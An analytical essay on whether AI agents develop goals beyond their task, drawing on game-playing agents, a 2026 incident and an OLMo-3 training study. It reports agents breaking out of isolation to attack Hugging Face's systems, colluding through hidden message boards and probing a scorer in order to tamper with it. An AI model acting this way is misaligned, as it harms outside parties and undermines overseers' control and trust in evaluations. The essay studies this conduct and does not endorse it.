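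Drexler later qualified his view because of language models. He learned from them that intelligence can emerge without goals, but also that a model can play the part of an AI with a bounded task or of one planning world conquest, depending on its prompt. He also came to think that general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had expected. A model given a task that ends may still adopt a goal that continues after it.

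### Three barriers around the games

The effects of AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's behaviour stayed within a match because rewards stopped when the match ended, each agent began the next match with a fresh memory, and all its actions were game moves.

Because of the reward barrier, training gave an agent no credit for improving its chances in later matches. Suppose AlphaStar could raise its chance of winning the next match from 50% to 70% by lowering its chance in the present one from 60% to 55%. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this lowers its expected reward by 0.10 now and raises it by 0.40 later. Training on single matches counts only the decrease and so discourages the choice, whereas training on pairs of matches would count both changes, a net gain of 0.30, and encourage it. OpenAI also discounted future rewards, so its agents got less credit for later rewards even within a match.

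This barrier mattered in AlphaStar's league, where a main agent was more likely to meet an opponent again after losing to it. An agent optimising its record over many matches might have lost to a weak opponent on purpose to face it again. DeepMind's training would have discouraged this, because it penalised the deliberate loss and gave no credit for the easier matches that followed.

An agent had no memory of earlier matches, so it could not carry out a plan that spanned several of them. For example, it could not remember that a particular opponent was vulnerable to early attacks and exploit this the next day. Training carried information between matches by adjusting the network, but the agent could not choose what to preserve.

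AlphaStar had a vast range of possible actions, but none of them let it copy a file or send a message to someone outside the game.

The effect of removing a barrier depends on which one is removed. An agent that remembered its opponents but was rewarded for single matches would use its memory to win the current match, and would still have no reason to invest in later ones. But if its actions could reach its opponent's computer, it might crash that computer to win, causing damage outside the game even though its reward depended only on the match.

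The games also can't show that the agents lacked lasting goals. An agent whose goal is to win this match and one whose goal is to win every match will usually choose the same moves if nothing they do carries over to later matches, so rewarding those moves shouldn't favour either goal. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show only that training for strong competitive play doesn't have to reward lasting goals.

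### Goals that end with the task

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith distinguished within-episode goals, which concern only what happens before an episode ends, from beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens afterwards. He defines an episode as the period over which training gives a model an incentive to care about the consequences of its actions. This may be longer than what engineers call an episode. If they reward an agent for its record over a series of matches, the whole series is one episode in Carlsmith's sense.

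He was mainly concerned with models that might behave well during training in order to gain power later. A model needs a beyond-episode goal to have that motive. If its goal ends with the episode, it gains nothing by waiting until people trust it, so it lacks one important reason for deception.

The end of the episode does not remove the incentive to do harm before it. Suppose a company gives an agent one day to increase an online shop's sales, and the agent deletes a competitor's product listings. The agent may have no interest in what happens the next day, but the listings will still be gone. Nobody can reset the outside world the way StarCraft II resets its map after every match.

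An agent with a time limit also has reason to acquire something if there is enough time left to gain more from it than it took to get. For example, a worker built early in a StarCraft II match can gather more minerals than it took to build. Similarly, an agent with a day-long task benefits from spending ten minutes stealing a password if the password saves it an hour's work. A ten-second task would leave no time for the theft, but developers want agents that can do longer work.

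### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

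Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets, and that OpenAI said the agents had acted to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent. The next month, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

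Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete as intended. An agent that values only passing will prefer any method with some chance of passing to an honest attempt with none. Learning about the scorer, like scouting in StarCraft II, was useful because it could change what the agent did next. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so they tried to find out what it would accept.

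This supports the claim that agents may take more than their task allows better than AlphaStar's mining does, because the evaluation did not require attacking another company. It is also close to the example Zoellner wanted, since nobody had designed the evaluation to demonstrate instrumental convergence, and the agents could have reported that they could not do the task.

A goal of passing the evaluation is enough to explain much of this behaviour. In a separate summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that most of the agents' reasons for joining the attack were about passing the evaluation. The most common reason was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain credentials or shared infrastructure. Information and resources are both on Bostrom's list, and the agents did not need long-term goals to seek them.

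This explanation fits some of the agents' help for one another less well. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Greenblatt adds that agents recruited others to end their own runs deliberately, so that the group could learn from what the scorer did. An agent cannot use what the others learn after its run has ended, so if it cared only about its own score, it had no reason to volunteer unless it already expected to fail.

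Some agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others may have done what another agent asked. Training could also have taught them to help each other, as OpenAI Five's shared rewards taught its heroes to give up gold for a teammate. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that period. We therefore can't tell whether the agents that gave up their runs had goals beyond their own episodes.

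The message board also weakened the memory barrier. An agent's messages stayed on the board after its run ended, where agents that OpenAI started later could read them, and one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Drexler had suggested preventing collusion by using many different systems with no memory of earlier problems and little view of each other's actions. OpenAI ran many agents, but the message board let them see what others were doing and respond repeatedly. One model also produced most of the activity, so the agents were less varied than he recommended.

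### Testing a language model during training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can eventually reduce instrumental reasoning in OLMo-3, an open language model. The study gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The prompts cover behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5.

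The developers first trained OLMo-3 on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
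| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The count rose by 16 answers between the first row and the peak, and 10 of these had appeared by the end of preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly chance, since the versions tested just before and after it scored much lower. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of them at step 200. Two judges who each flagged half the answers at random would agree on about 50%.

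The later fall is more convincing. Compared with the version trained only on example answers, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's abstract and results section give different p-values for the fall, but all are 0.03 or lower. The rate of instrumental answers also fell in a larger OLMo-3 model, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its first and last stages.

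Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to seek resources or deceive anyone. This fits Bostrom's view that instrumental goals depend on the situation. The training may instead have made the model less likely to write about seeking resources or deceiving people, without changing what it would do as an agent. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached the limit before describing a plan.

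All three barriers were in place in this study. The model's reward depended on the current problem, it answered each test prompt separately, and it could only produce text. The prompts described powers it did not have, such as access to a conference's attendee database. The model still gave instrumental answers at every stage, although the barriers prevented it from acting on them.

### Inferring motives from what models write

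*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises how researchers attribute motives to language models. It compares studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence of linguistic creativity. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs.

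Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming makes similar mistakes. It relies too often on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, doesn't specify what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human beliefs and desires. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If the model wavers, this looks like resistance to shutdown. But a model might waver similarly if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, and nobody would find that threatening.

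Some of the prompts in the OLMo-3 study are open to the same objection. One puts the model in charge of organising a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, then asks for any steps that people might not notice and whether the model would consider subtle approaches. A model that describes secret steps may just be following instructions. It has also learned from text in which people scheme for power, much as AlphaStar learned from replays in which people mine resources.

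Alparslan and colleagues gave every version of the model the same prompts, so the changes during training are better evidence than the rate at any one stage. But the final model may have become less responsive to hints rather than less inclined to seek power. They could test this by giving each version two sets of prompts, one hinting at secret steps that would help with the task and one hinting at secret steps that would not. If the rate fell equally on both, the cause would probably be a change in how the model responds to hints.

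Some of these criticisms, published a year earlier, apply less to the Hugging Face incident. The agents attacked real systems, nobody had written a story to provoke the attacks, and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts rather than a few anecdotes. The agents' motives are less certain. The investigators inferred them partly from the reasoning the agents wrote while working, which may not reveal why a model acts. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which models often changed their answers because of a hint, but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

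Researchers could test the proposed motive by repeating the evaluation in a simulated network and telling only some agents exactly how the scorer works. If agents attack in order to understand the scorer, agents that already understand it should attack much less often. This applies the switching test from the games to information. Giving some agents solvable tasks would also show how much of the behaviour depends on having no honest way to pass.

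### Comparing the barriers

| Case | Reward or score ended with the task | Memory ended with the task | Actions stayed inside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar and OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Apparently: each agent had its own task to pass | No: messages remained for later agents | No |
| OLMo-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes: it only wrote text |

The three cases in the table can't establish that the agents in July 2026 did harm because two barriers failed. The language models also differed from the game agents in their training, knowledge and tasks. OpenAI's language models could recognise a password and knew what it was for. AlphaStar had learned only about StarCraft II, so it probably could not have used an internet connection even if DeepMind had given it one. Its games therefore didn't test whether the barriers would hold against an agent able to exploit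 a gap.

A direct experiment would put copies of one capable agent in a simulated network and vary each barrier separately. Researchers could reward the agent for one task or a series, keep or erase its notes, and open or close its access to a simulated company outside the task, giving eight combinations. An agent with a within-episode goal might break into the company whenever it had access and doing so helped with the current task, but it should not lower its own score to leave something useful for the next run. If agents rewarded for single tasks repeatedly lowered their scores to help later runs, even when nobody had asked them to and they could still have passed, that would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal.
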